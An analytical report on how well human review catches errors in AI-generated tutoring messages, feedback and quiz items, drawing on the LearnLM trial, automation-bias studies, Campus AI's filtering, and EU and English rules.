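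In a supervised session, LearnLM received the question, the student's answer, the likely misconception and an explanation of the correct answer. It was prompted to ask short questions that would lead students to find their own mistakes, and not to give the answer. The tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft, and was supposed to keep revising it until they would be happy to send it themselves. LearnLM was also instructed not to reveal that it was a bot, although the researchers had told students beforehand that tutors might use AI.

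### What the tutors changed

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% with drafts in which tutors changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The median edit changed 59 characters.

| Main reason for the edit | Share of the 926 edits | Share of all drafts | Example |
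|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | 11% | The student has the right answer, so the tutor explains the last step instead of asking for a justification |
| Clarity of facts or context | 33.6% | 9% | The tutor asks how many students are in the class, instead of what subtracting 0 from 20 means |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | 5% | The tutor changes "Okay" to "Great" |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the first attempt at sorting the edits, and researchers and two tutors then checked and refined its categories.

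The pacing edits show a fault that a check for answer leakage would miss. LearnLM followed its instructions and kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem. One summed up a typical student's reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

The 74.4% approval rate is for individual drafts, so it does not show how many sessions could have run without a tutor. A typical session had about eight drafts, so if edits fell at random, only 9% of sessions would have needed none (0.744⁸). The real share was likely higher because edits probably clustered in difficult sessions, but the researchers did not report it.

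### What the students learned

The researchers compared three results, adjusting each for the student's earlier performance:

| Result | Static hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one correct answer in the unit after help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

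The last row is the best test of learning, because the students answered that question before receiving any help with it. Those who had just finished a supervised LearnLM session did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had worked with a human tutor alone. The 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so supervised LearnLM may have been slightly worse or much better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that it was better.

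Even this may overstate the certainty. The comparison uses 704 observations from at most 74 students. The analysis adjusted for each student's starting level, but apparently treated repeated sessions with the same student as otherwise independent. Three of the interviewed tutors also said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts. If they used its style of questioning in their own sessions, the trial would understate the difference.

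The comparison with static hints is also only partly random. Students who cancelled a tutoring session before the first message arrived received a hint instead and were included in the hint group. If impatient students cancelled more often, the hints would look less effective than they were. This is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 25 points on the second try.

All three results come from the same day's work or even the same few minutes, so the trial does not show what students remembered a month later. Google and Eedi also had an interest in a good result for their own product.

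### The missing group

Tutors reviewed every LearnLM draft before a student saw it, so the good results could have come mainly from the drafts, from the tutors' changes to a quarter of them, or from having a teacher ready to take over. A later trial could separate these effects without leaving children unprotected. Tutors could block only harmful or false messages in half the sessions and edit freely in the other half. The difference in results would show how much the edits to pacing and tone helped.

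The tutor's time accounts for almost all the cost of a supervised session. After the trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors worked as usual while six others played students, starting a new conversation every minute until the tutors could not keep up.

| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Sessions at the same time | 2.3 | 3.5 |
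| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Supervising the model let each tutor handle about 16% more sessions per hour. The model cost less than half a penny per session, so tutoring without a reviewer would be more than 200 times cheaper. Nobody knows how much worse it would be.

The simulation also measured capacity at the point where a tutor asked for help or left a student waiting for over a minute. It did not measure how carefully tutors read the drafts at that point. A tutor with three or four conversations open might well approve a plausible message after only glancing at it.

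### Errors in approved messages

When the tutors went back over the edited drafts, they found no harmful content but five factual errors. In one draft, LearnLM asked a student to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor corrected the number to 3. Another contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle".

The researchers present the five errors as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts, but the search covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. This percentage assumes that the other 2,691 drafts, which tutors approved, contained no errors, and the tutors' approval is the only evidence for that.

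How many errors got through depends on the tutors' catch rate, which the trial did not measure:

total errors = errors caught / catch rate

| If tutors caught | Errors in all drafts | Errors sent to students |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of errors | about 6 | about 1 |
| 50% of errors | 10 | 5 |
| 20% of errors | 25 | 20 |

Even 20 errors would be a low rate for more than 3,600 messages. The trial is therefore good evidence that factual errors were uncommon, but it does not establish a rate of 0.1%. A second tutor could have narrowed the range by reading a random sample of approved messages. If the tutor had found no errors in a sample of 300, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the rate among approved messages was below about 1%. The researchers could also have planted a few errors in practice sessions and counted how many the tutors caught.

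### Whether teachers defer to the draft

People tend to rely too much on automated systems and discount signs that the systems are wrong, which is called automation bias. Teachers do approve most drafts. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined how 117 teachers used a platform called Tutoria to review 1,349 drafts of feedback on short answers. They sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, close to the figure in the LearnLM trial. Fifty-seven teachers never edited a draft, while about a tenth edited at least two-thirds of theirs.

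The number of teachers who never edited a draft may be less worrying than it sounds. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, but this varied so much that many must have seen only a few. A teacher who edits 22% of drafts would still leave three in a row unedited 47% of the time. Teachers had also marked the student's answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before asking for a draft, so the model had less to get wrong.

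When teachers did edit, they usually shortened the text, and they often replaced explanations with plain corrections. Edited drafts fell from 48 words to 41 on average. Shorter feedback may suit students who find long feedback hard to read, but the cuts can also remove the explanation of the mistake. Borchers and colleagues did not measure whether students learned more from the edited versions, so the edits were not necessarily improvements, just as approved messages are not necessarily accurate.

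Experts may approve most messages because the drafts are good or because they defer to the model. To tell which, researchers need material they know is wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, which the teachers could revise. Some teachers read that another person had given the score and others that an AI had. The preregistered study measured how far the revised score remained from a fair one.

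The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports on an experiment with 1,300 teachers. When a harsh score was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's, the gap that remained after teachers reviewed it was 22% larger. For example, if teachers left a score 10 marks too low when they thought a colleague had given it, they would leave it about 12 marks too low when they thought an AI had. The 22% refers to the size of the gap, not the share of teachers who gave in. The work and the scores were identical, so the label must have caused the difference.

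This is strong evidence of deference to AI grades, but only indirect evidence about tutoring messages. A grade is a single number, whereas a reviewer can check a hint against the question and the student's answer. A hint's fluent wording might make a false statement harder to spot, but the experiment did not vary the wording. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that "whether human oversight actually works tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

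The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Approving a message in a tutoring interface is likewise easier than rewriting it. The tutors in the LearnLM trial became more comfortable with AI during the trial, and their average rating rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5. This might reflect justified trust, but a favourable view of AI went with fewer corrections in the labelling experiment.

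Some reviewers do use drafts critically. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), university teaching assistants adapted feedback drafts more often than they copied them. The drafts also helped them find mistakes they had missed. For 3.9% of submissions, they said they would have given a lower grade after seeing the draft. A lower grade is an improvement only if the draft was right, and given how teachers treated harsh AI scores, a developer should check those cases.

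### AIDA and Tutor CoPilot

Two tools from 2024 reduced the pressure to approve by producing text only when a teacher asked for it. In *Oversight in Action*, Qiao, Denny and Giacaman (2024) describe AIDA, an assistant for a course discussion forum at the University of Auckland. They chose a forum because students there already expect to wait for an answer, which gives the instructor time to review it.

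When a student posted a question, the instructor could answer it directly or type a command to get help from AIDA. AIDA then listed up to five similar questions from earlier discussions and up to five relevant pieces of course material. The instructor chose which to include, added any instructions, and received a private draft from GPT-4 to edit and publish. Choosing the sources first gave the instructor a basis for judging the draft.

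The instructor could also publish the answer anonymously, so that it looked like a post from another student. Students knew that the forum included an AI tool, but not which posts came from it. Anonymous posting may encourage discussion, but it also removes a reason for students to read an answer more sceptically.

AIDA ran for the first six weeks of a second-year programming course. The instructor said it reduced the workload but struggled with complex questions that depended on context. This is useful evidence about the workflow, but it comes from one instructor and has no comparison group.

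Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger trial of Tutor CoPilot from March to May 2024, with 783 tutors and 1,013 students at American schools. Most of the students were from low-income families. The tutors taught mathematics by chat. Half of the tutors, chosen at random, had a button that produced three suggested replies from GPT-4, each based on a different teaching strategy. A tutor could edit a suggestion, ask for another or ignore them all.

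At the end of a lesson, students took a short test, called an exit ticket, without help. They passed it in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with tutors who did not. For students of the tutors rated lowest before the trial, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their reasoning more often and gave less generic praise.

Tutors used the button in only 29% of the sessions where they had it. If the tool made no difference in the other sessions, an average gain of 4 points implies a gain of about 14 points when tutors used it (4 / 0.29), which matches the researchers' estimate. But tutors who learned a good question from one suggestion could have asked it again without pressing the button, which would make the estimate too high.

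The latest version of the study reports no significant gain on year-end mathematics tests, which the researchers had originally planned as the main outcome. Students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, and the trial lasted only about seven weeks, so a small effect would have been very hard to detect. As in the LearnLM trial, no students received messages directly from the model.

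### Later trials with teachers in charge

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) extended the approach to written work in a trial of FeedbackWriter, which drafts essay comments for teaching assistants. The trial randomly assigned 354 students in an introductory economics course to receive feedback that the assistants wrote either alone or with AI suggestions. Students in the AI group produced significantly better revisions.

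The interface makes it harder to approve a comment without thinking about the essay. For each item on a marking checklist, it finds the relevant passage and judges whether the student has met the requirement. The assistant can reject that judgment as well as edit the comment, according to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026).

The assistants' edits, like those in the LearnLM trial, added help where the model had been too strict. FeedbackWriter was instructed not to reveal answers, so its comments were sometimes too vague for a student who had nearly got a term right. One assistant kept the comment but added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

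FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial in which students felt less motivated when their teachers had access to an AI teaching assistant. Students whose teachers had been weaker before the trial also scored lower on final exams.

This is the opposite of the Tutor CoPilot result, where the students of weaker tutors gained most. The difference may be due to the tools. Tutor CoPilot offered short suggestions during a conversation, based on how experienced teachers respond to mistakes, and tutors could see from the student's next message whether a suggestion had worked. A teacher who uses AI to prepare a whole lesson gets much less immediate feedback. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to assume that a teacher's presence makes AI material safe, since the teachers who most need help may also be the least able to spot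 a poor draft.

### Seven teachers and 143 mathematics problems

*Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) shows what teachers correct when they have time to work on a text. The researchers asked seven American teachers to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to adapt problems from their mathematics curriculum to their students' interests. The teachers wrote 143 problems for classes totaling 521 students.

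The teachers rarely accepted the first version of a problem. They used 558 prompts, or 3.9 per problem, and many of the follow-ups were about realism. When ChatGPT turned a problem about a plane into one about a car, a teacher had to ask for a driver who obeyed the speed limit. Another teacher replaced curtain rods with something that twelve-year-olds might buy. Teachers also objected to a problem that tracked a person's weight and to one in which ChatGPT had changed a boy and a girl into two boys. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* reports a case in which the AI proposed a game made of square blocks for a lesson on radius and diameter.

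A mathematical check would miss most of these faults. The teachers could miss faults too, because they did not always know the games and celebrities their students liked. Some asked ChatGPT to choose a popular reference or to confirm that one was still popular, so they relied on the same model to write the content and to check it.

Students rated the problems 2.5 out of 5 for interest on average. Many wanted a reference to their own favourite game or singer, which no single version could provide for a whole class. Few students identified specific errors. Of 446 answers to a question about inaccuracies, 13 described an unrealistic situation and 5 an unrealistic number or quantity. These low counts are reassuring, but many students did not answer the question properly or said the topic wasn't one of their interests.

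Each problem took about four minutes. One version of a ten-problem set would take 40 minutes, and the four versions the researchers had first hoped for would take nearly three hours. Problems made with three to five prompts seemed to get the best ratings, but this is only a correlation, and harder problems may both need more prompts and please students less.

The teachers probably checked more carefully than they would have alone, because they had two hours of training and researchers watched them work and asked them to explain their choices. Even so, Walkington and colleagues conclude that involving a teacher does not guarantee that checking will happen or that it will work.

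Automated checks can take over some of this work. In *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*, Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues (2026) gave eight teachers a system much like the one Ikram and colleagues tested. AI agents check each problem before the teacher sees it. The teachers created 212 problems and assigned them to their classes. The agents found many unrealistic details in the drafts, and teachers and students reported few in the final versions. Both groups still wanted to change the specific references to students' interests, so the agents were more useful for checking realism than for judging what a particular class would like.

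### Tutoring without a reviewer

*StudentBench* (Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) tested AI tutors whose messages nobody screened during tutoring. It describes these tutors as autonomous and contrasts them with the supervised tutor in the LearnLM trial. Each *StudentBench* tutor was a general-purpose language model with one prompt for planning the lesson and another for the conversation. Experts later compared some of the lesson plans.

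The study included 2,383 adults preparing for questions like those on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. They took a 27-question test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, spent an hour on an assigned activity, and then took a matching test without help. They were assigned to work with one of 13 AI tutors by typed chat, work with an expert human tutor by video, or watch unrelated videos.

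After adjustment for starting scores, the AI group gained 6.15 percentage points more than the group that watched videos, or between one and two extra correct answers. Its gain was 0.58 points smaller than that of the human-tutored group, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points smaller to 1.03 points larger. The whole interval lay within 4.09 points of zero, the limit the researchers had set for calling the two kinds of tutoring equivalent. The result also held for mathematics alone, but not for verbal reasoning alone.

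That limit of 4.09 points is generous, at two-thirds of the benefit of AI tutoring over the videos. The interval is narrower, but it is still consistent with AI tutoring being about a quarter less beneficial than human tutoring. The human tutoring sample was also small, with 140 sessions and nine tutors for each subject. Because no group practised GRE questions without tutoring, some of the gain may have come from the practice rather than the tutoring.

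The exclusions matter more for schools. The researchers removed 186 AI sessions in which the participant had sent too few messages or attempted too few problems, but they list no similar requirement for sessions with human tutors. If people who lose interest in an AI tutor also learn less from it, removing them makes the AI look better. Adults with a $50 payment and an exam to think about are likely to keep going, but teenagers may not be. In the LearnLM trial, the supervising tutors made nearly half their edits to stop teenagers from becoming exasperated.

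*StudentBench* shows that model tutoring can produce short-term gains without a person reading each message. Its models were much newer than LearnLM, so LearnLM's approval rate probably understates what current tutors can do. These findings may partly apply to older school students who are motivated and working on mathematics with definite answers. They apply less well to younger children, essay subjects or ordinary homework, where students may want the answer more than the lesson, as they often did in the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues.

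Adults are also better able to protect themselves from a tutor's mistakes. Participants in *StudentBench* could press a button to dispute the answer to a practice problem, and with GPT-5.4 mini they disputed about 11% of the mathematics answers they saw. Some of those disputes must have been the participants' own errors. But an eleven-year-old just learning to add fractions would often not know enough to dispute an answer. GRE scores also give no evidence about how a tutor should respond when a child types something that suggests they are in danger.

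## Expert review in large-scale content production

A company that generates tens of thousands of quiz questions has to decide which ones an expert will read. Experts can approve every item, read a random sample, read only the items that an automated check has flagged, or approve a whole release at once. Producers may call any of these "expert review", but these methods protect students to very different degrees.

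### From templates to generated test items

Test publishers faced this problem before chatbots became common. In older automatic item generation, an expert designed a question template, such as a word problem with gaps for the numbers, and a program filled the gaps. The expert's time went into the template, and one good template could produce any number of sound questions. However, Attali, Runge and colleagues (2022) explain in *The interactive reading task* that each template needed a highly skilled expert, and that the method worked mainly for content that fits templates easily, such as mathematics.

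At Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app and an English test, Attali and colleagues used a language model to write reading passages and a range of questions about each one, so there was no longer a template to approve. Their term "fully automated" referred to the writing of the items. They piloted hundreds of passages and thousands of questions in the practice version of the test to see how the items performed. Two years later, in *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task*, Runge, Attali and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to an interactive listening task, which is more complicated to create.

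A pilot can reveal faults that an expert might miss. If strong test takers get a question wrong as often as weak ones, or most of them choose the same option marked wrong, the answer key may be wrong or the question ambiguous. But a pilot only works if many people answer each question.

### A filter and a sample at Campus AI

Campus AI is a mobile app for test preparation. A student uploads lecture notes or a practice test, and a language model divides the material into "knowledge components", small pieces of knowledge such as what a U wave on a heart trace means. It then writes several exercises for each component. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, counted 567,000 components for 13,000 students. The app creates components separately for each student's uploads, so most were practised by only one student.

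This also makes expert approval very time-consuming. At two minutes per exercise, checking just one exercise for each component would take 18,900 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. Each check would usually protect only one student, whereas two minutes spent on a national test question could protect thousands.

Campus AI therefore relies on a panel of language models, which rejects about 36% of the exercises. Eight teachers of Advanced Placement courses (university-level courses in American high schools) then rated 446 exercises that had passed. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

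| Teacher's rating | Exercises | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 386 | 86.5% |
| Confusing | 25 | 5.6% |
| More than one valid answer | 16 | 3.6% |
| Incorrect | 10 | 2.2% |
| Irrelevant | 9 | 2.0% |

The 2.2% is a narrow measure of error. When an exercise has two valid answers, a student may give a right answer and be marked wrong, which does much the same harm as a faulty key. Faulty keys and second valid answers together affected 5.8% of the exercises.

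Most exercises also had only one rater. More than one teacher rated 37 exercises, with a kappa of 0.54, and both called 26 of these (70%) good. The sample is small, but it suggests that a second teacher would have objected to some of the 386 exercises that the first approved.

The larger gap is that nobody rated the exercises the panel had rejected, so the effect of the filter is unknown. Suppose Campus AI generates 10,000 drafts. The panel rejects 3,600 and passes 6,400, of which about 141 are incorrect. How well the panel did depends on the rejected pile:

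| Share of rejected drafts that were incorrect | Incorrect drafts rejected | Panel's catch rate | Incorrect share of all 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 79 | 36% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 360 | 72% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 1,080 | 88% | 12.2% |

All three rows fit the published figures equally well. In the first row, the panel is no better at finding incorrect exercises than a program that rejects 36% of drafts at random, and it could be rejecting about 3,100 good drafts. Rating 200 rejected drafts would take less than seven hours and would easily distinguish these cases.

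Beauchesne and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate that a typical student needed 7.22 practice attempts to reach 80% correct, compared with 6.54 in earlier research on expert-designed material. This is encouraging for the app as a whole, but no group practised with unfiltered exercises. The analysis also left out components with fewer than five attempts, so a student who met a bad question and gave up may not appear in it.

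### What an hour of review buys

Checking all 6,400 exercises at two minutes each would take experts about 213 hours, or an hour and a half for each of the estimated 141 incorrect exercises. Because the teachers found only ten incorrect exercises in their sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 70 to 260.

The next table compares ways to reduce the time experts spend on review. It assumes that experts recognise every incorrect exercise they read, which is optimistic, and that an automated check flags a tenth of the exercises, including half of the incorrect ones.

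| Form of review | Exercises read | Expert hours | Incorrect exercises removed | Incorrect exercises released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every item | 6,400 | 213 | 141 | 0 |
| Read flagged items only | 640 | 21 | about 70 | about 71 |
| Read a random sample | 300 | 10 | about 7 | about 134 |
| Sign off after a brief look | 50 | 1.7 | about 1 | about 140 |

Flagging is the most efficient way to remove errors, taking about 18 minutes of expert time for each one. Its weakness is that experts never see the false passes, which probably include many poor distractors.

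A producer can use a random sample to decide whether to release a batch, although checking the sample removes hardly any errors. Suppose experts read 100 exercises and approve the batch only if they find at most one incorrect. The review takes just over three hours. A batch with an error rate of 0.5% passes 91% of the time, one with Campus AI's rate of 2.2% passes 35% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% passes 4% of the time. When a batch fails, the producer can look for a common cause, such as a poor source document or an instruction that the generator follows incorrectly, and correct it for every item.

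The sample should cover many topics. The producer learns much less from a hundred exercises on ten knowledge components than from a hundred exercises on a hundred components, because exercises on the same component are likely to share its faults.

A brief look before sign-off gives little assurance. If 2.2% of exercises are incorrect, a sample of 50 has about a one-in-three chance of containing no errors, so a reviewer could honestly report a clean sample from a batch with 141 errors.

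For practice exercises, experts should probably review only the flagged items and a small random sample of the rest. They should still read every question in an exam, because an error can lose a student marks and many students get the same questions.

### Reviewing the plan before the text

Experts can also review material earlier in the production process. At Campus AI, four college instructors compared 361 knowledge components with their own course materials. They found 75.3% very clear, 12.7% somewhat clear and 11.9% unclear. They also judged 23% unimportant for the learning objective and about 13% too basic or too advanced for the course.

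A fault at this stage affects every exercise on the component. Reviewers who see only the exercises may not notice it, because a question can be correct and well written but test something the course does not need. An expert who removes one poor component saves a colleague from reading all of its exercises.

The same reasoning lies behind the approval gates in *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026), which describes a pipeline that writes guides to AI tools for working professionals. A human operator chooses the topic, approves an outline of four to seven sections, and later approves the complete guide with its advertising posts. Between these two approvals, the system may interrupt the operator with at most one question.

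An operator can reject a bad outline in a minute or two, before the system writes anything else. But an invented command on the fifth page won't appear in the outline, so accuracy depends on the second gate and the checks before it. The model that writes the guide checks its own work against checklists, with no separate reviewer. The model's rules require every fact to come from official documentation. Videos and forum posts may influence only the choice of topic and the style.

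The pipeline published 26 documented guides between March and July 2026. The operator reported spending about an hour and a half a week on three guides, or 30 minutes each, including publication and scheduling. A later version, which left out most of the distribution work, took about 10 minutes of the operator's time per guide. Both times are estimates rather than measurements.

The original guides usually had a main page and six subpages. If the later ones were as long, the operator's ten minutes allowed less than a minute and a half per page, even if none of that time went to the outline. That is enough to notice a missing section or an odd tone, but not to run the commands and check that they work. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure factual errors, so the second gate may catch many of them or hardly any.

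The pipeline makes good use of corrections. It records problems that the operator repeatedly fixes, and the writing model reads this record before writing the next guide, so one correction can improve many later texts. A second feedback loop changes the writing rules based on reactions, comments and shares on the posts that advertise the guides. This loop is less useful for teaching, because a guide with a wrong command can still have a popular advertisement. Nobody tested whether readers learned anything from the guides.

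### A specified review and a completed one

A detailed plan for expert review is easy to mistake for evidence that experts reviewed the text. In *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026) are unusually open about the difference between planned and completed review. Their framework, published in July 2026, produced about 3,000 pages on systems of cooperating AI agents, along with practice questions for an NVIDIA professional exam.

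The framework specifies automated checks, then review by subject experts, then a permanent audit record. The automated checks gave mixed results:

| Automated check | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on a sample of 20 examples | 95% |
| Invalid references between chapters | 0 of 268 |
| Chapters that met the standard for teaching progression | 5 of 10 |
| Assessment material, as a share of the target | 63% |

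The accuracy figure rests on so few examples that the true rate could be as low as 75%. The result for references is firmer, but a statement with a valid reference can still be false. Half of the chapters failed the check on progression, and the team had not yet made the repairs at publication. The team did complete the question bank of 530 questions. Nguyen and colleagues rightly argue that checks that can reject content are more credible than checks that approve everything.

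Expert sign-off was "not yet fully evidenced in execution records". Reading the whole knowledge base once at two minutes a page would take 100 hours, and checking its technical claims would take much longer.

Nguyen and colleagues cite outside evidence. Three learners used the material to prepare for the exam, and all passed. Even if the true pass rate were 50%, all three would pass one time in eight. An American association of state accountancy boards also approved continuing education credits for a programme built on the framework, but its review covers how a programme is designed and delivered. Neither result can show how many false statements remain in 3,000 pages.

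For each piece of knowledge, the framework records at least two documented misconceptions before any question exists, and the generator builds the wrong answer options from them. People write the misconceptions and rate the finished items. This uses expert judgment where automated reviewers are weak, and one well-described misconception can supply wrong options for many questions.

### Approval by every teacher, or by nobody

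Approving everything is more realistic when the course's own teacher is responsible and there is little material. *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding* (Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for Moodle, a widely used online course platform. A teacher asks for a quiz or study guide based on the course documents. The software marks the result "unreviewed" until the teacher has edited and approved it. The teacher can then export the quiz to the institution's question bank.

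The safe default is valuable because a teacher who forgets about a draft doesn't release it by accident. But it protects students only from material that goes through this process. Students can also talk to a chatbot and ask it for personal quizzes on any topic in the course, and its replies reach them directly. Ostrowska and colleagues say that a teacher must approve every generated quiz before students receive it, but they do not explain how a teacher could approve one that a student requests at midnight.

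The evaluation did not measure how many drafts teachers changed, how long their reviews took or what they missed. Eighteen people tried the system, and apparently only two were instructors. Participants rated it 4.44 out of 5 for resisting false statements, but most were students, who may not notice such errors. The system's answers also scored high on an automated test of agreement with the course documents.

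Learning Commons, which offers automated evaluators to developers of educational products, takes the opposite position. Its *Vet content quality in production* describes a loop in which an evaluator scores each text for its grade level, the school year it suits. If the text misses the target, a language model rewrites it using the evaluator's reasons and list of difficult words, and the evaluator scores the new version before release. The company says this kind of routine quality control requires no human review.

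That is plausible for grade level. The criterion is narrow, the evaluator follows a published scheme for text complexity, and a passage that is slightly too hard does limited harm. Developers can set stricter limits for texts that students read alone than for material a teacher will present. They can also log how often texts need rewriting to see when the original prompt needs fixing. But the company's page gives no error rates for the evaluator, and the same evaluator both triggers the rewrite and checks the result.

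A rewrite can also make a text worse in ways that a reading-level check doesn't detect. Suppose a passage for ten-year-olds says, "Most bacteria are harmless, although some cause serious disease." A model could shorten this to "Bacteria are harmless." The new sentence would pass the reading-level check, but it is false. Every rewritten text therefore needs to go through the factual checks again.

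The other evaluators are narrower than a general quality check. The evaluator for feedback on student writing is validated only for grades 8 and 9 and one type of task, and the mathematics evaluator judges whether a question matches a state's curriculum standards. A product that used only these evaluators would still need someone to decide whether its lessons were true and worth teaching.

### Substantive and ceremonial review

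*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial from substantive review. A ceremonial reviewer formally signs off the text, while a substantive reviewer questions the evidence behind it, the reasoning and the remaining uncertainty. According to the literature, substantive review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the text is very fluent.

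Mass production of teaching material creates both conditions. At Campus AI's error rate, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each exercise would come across an incorrect one about every hour and a half, and would probably stop expecting them. If reviewers caught only 40% of the incorrect exercises, about 85 of the 141 would remain after the 213 hours of checking.

Chaturvedi and colleagues say a reviewer needs to see the evidence for the text, the passages the system retrieved, some indication of uncertainty, and clear criteria. In practice, the design of the review screen matters as much as the review policy. For example, a reviewer who sees only the question "What is 1/2 + 1/3?", the options 5/6, 2/5 and 2/6, and a button marked "Approve" can confirm that 5/6 is right, but has to guess why the other options are there.

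An expert reviewer's screen should show the students' age, what the class has already covered, and the purpose of each wrong option. If the question is 1/2 + 1/3, the wrong option 2/5 reflects the common mistake of adding the top and bottom numbers separately, while 2/6 comes from finding the common denominator but forgetting to convert the top numbers. The reviewer can then check whether the class has learned common denominators, because if it hasn't, few students will make the second mistake. For a history question, the screen should show the source passage next to the claim, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for the passage or trust a citation without reading it.

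Reviewers who see the automated verdict first, as in CODE-GEN, may simply agree with it. A simple remedy is to hide the verdict and the answer key until the reviewer has answered the question. If the reviewer's answer differs from the key, both should be rechecked. Flagged items are an exception because the reviewer needs to know what to investigate, so the flag should describe the specific problem, such as "the key gives 2/5, but the calculation gives 5/6".

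Reviewers also need the authority to reject or change a text, and an employer who accepts the resulting delay. A reviewer who has to clear 300 items by the afternoon can rarely use that authority. Planting errors in the normal queue can show whether reviewers are checking the texts carefully. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that most independent evaluations of human oversight used simulated conditions, so there is little evidence about how reviewers perform in ordinary work.

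### What the rules require

Neither the European Union nor England requires an expert to approve every generated lesson. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight only for high-risk systems. The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists four such uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Writing lessons or quiz questions is not on the list, but a tutor that marks answers and uses the results to steer a student's learning may be covered. Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also state that systems on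 the education list always count as high-risk if they profile students. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, an amendment has postponed the rules for these uses until 2 December 2027. In England, the product safety standards in *Generative AI* are guidance, mainly for suppliers, and include content creation as a use. The standards on filtering and on withholding full answers apply to products for learners, while those on testing, security and governance also apply to tools for teachers. The standards say that suppliers should test each new version before release and that makers of learner-facing products should publish records of expert oversight, but they do not call for expert approval of each text.
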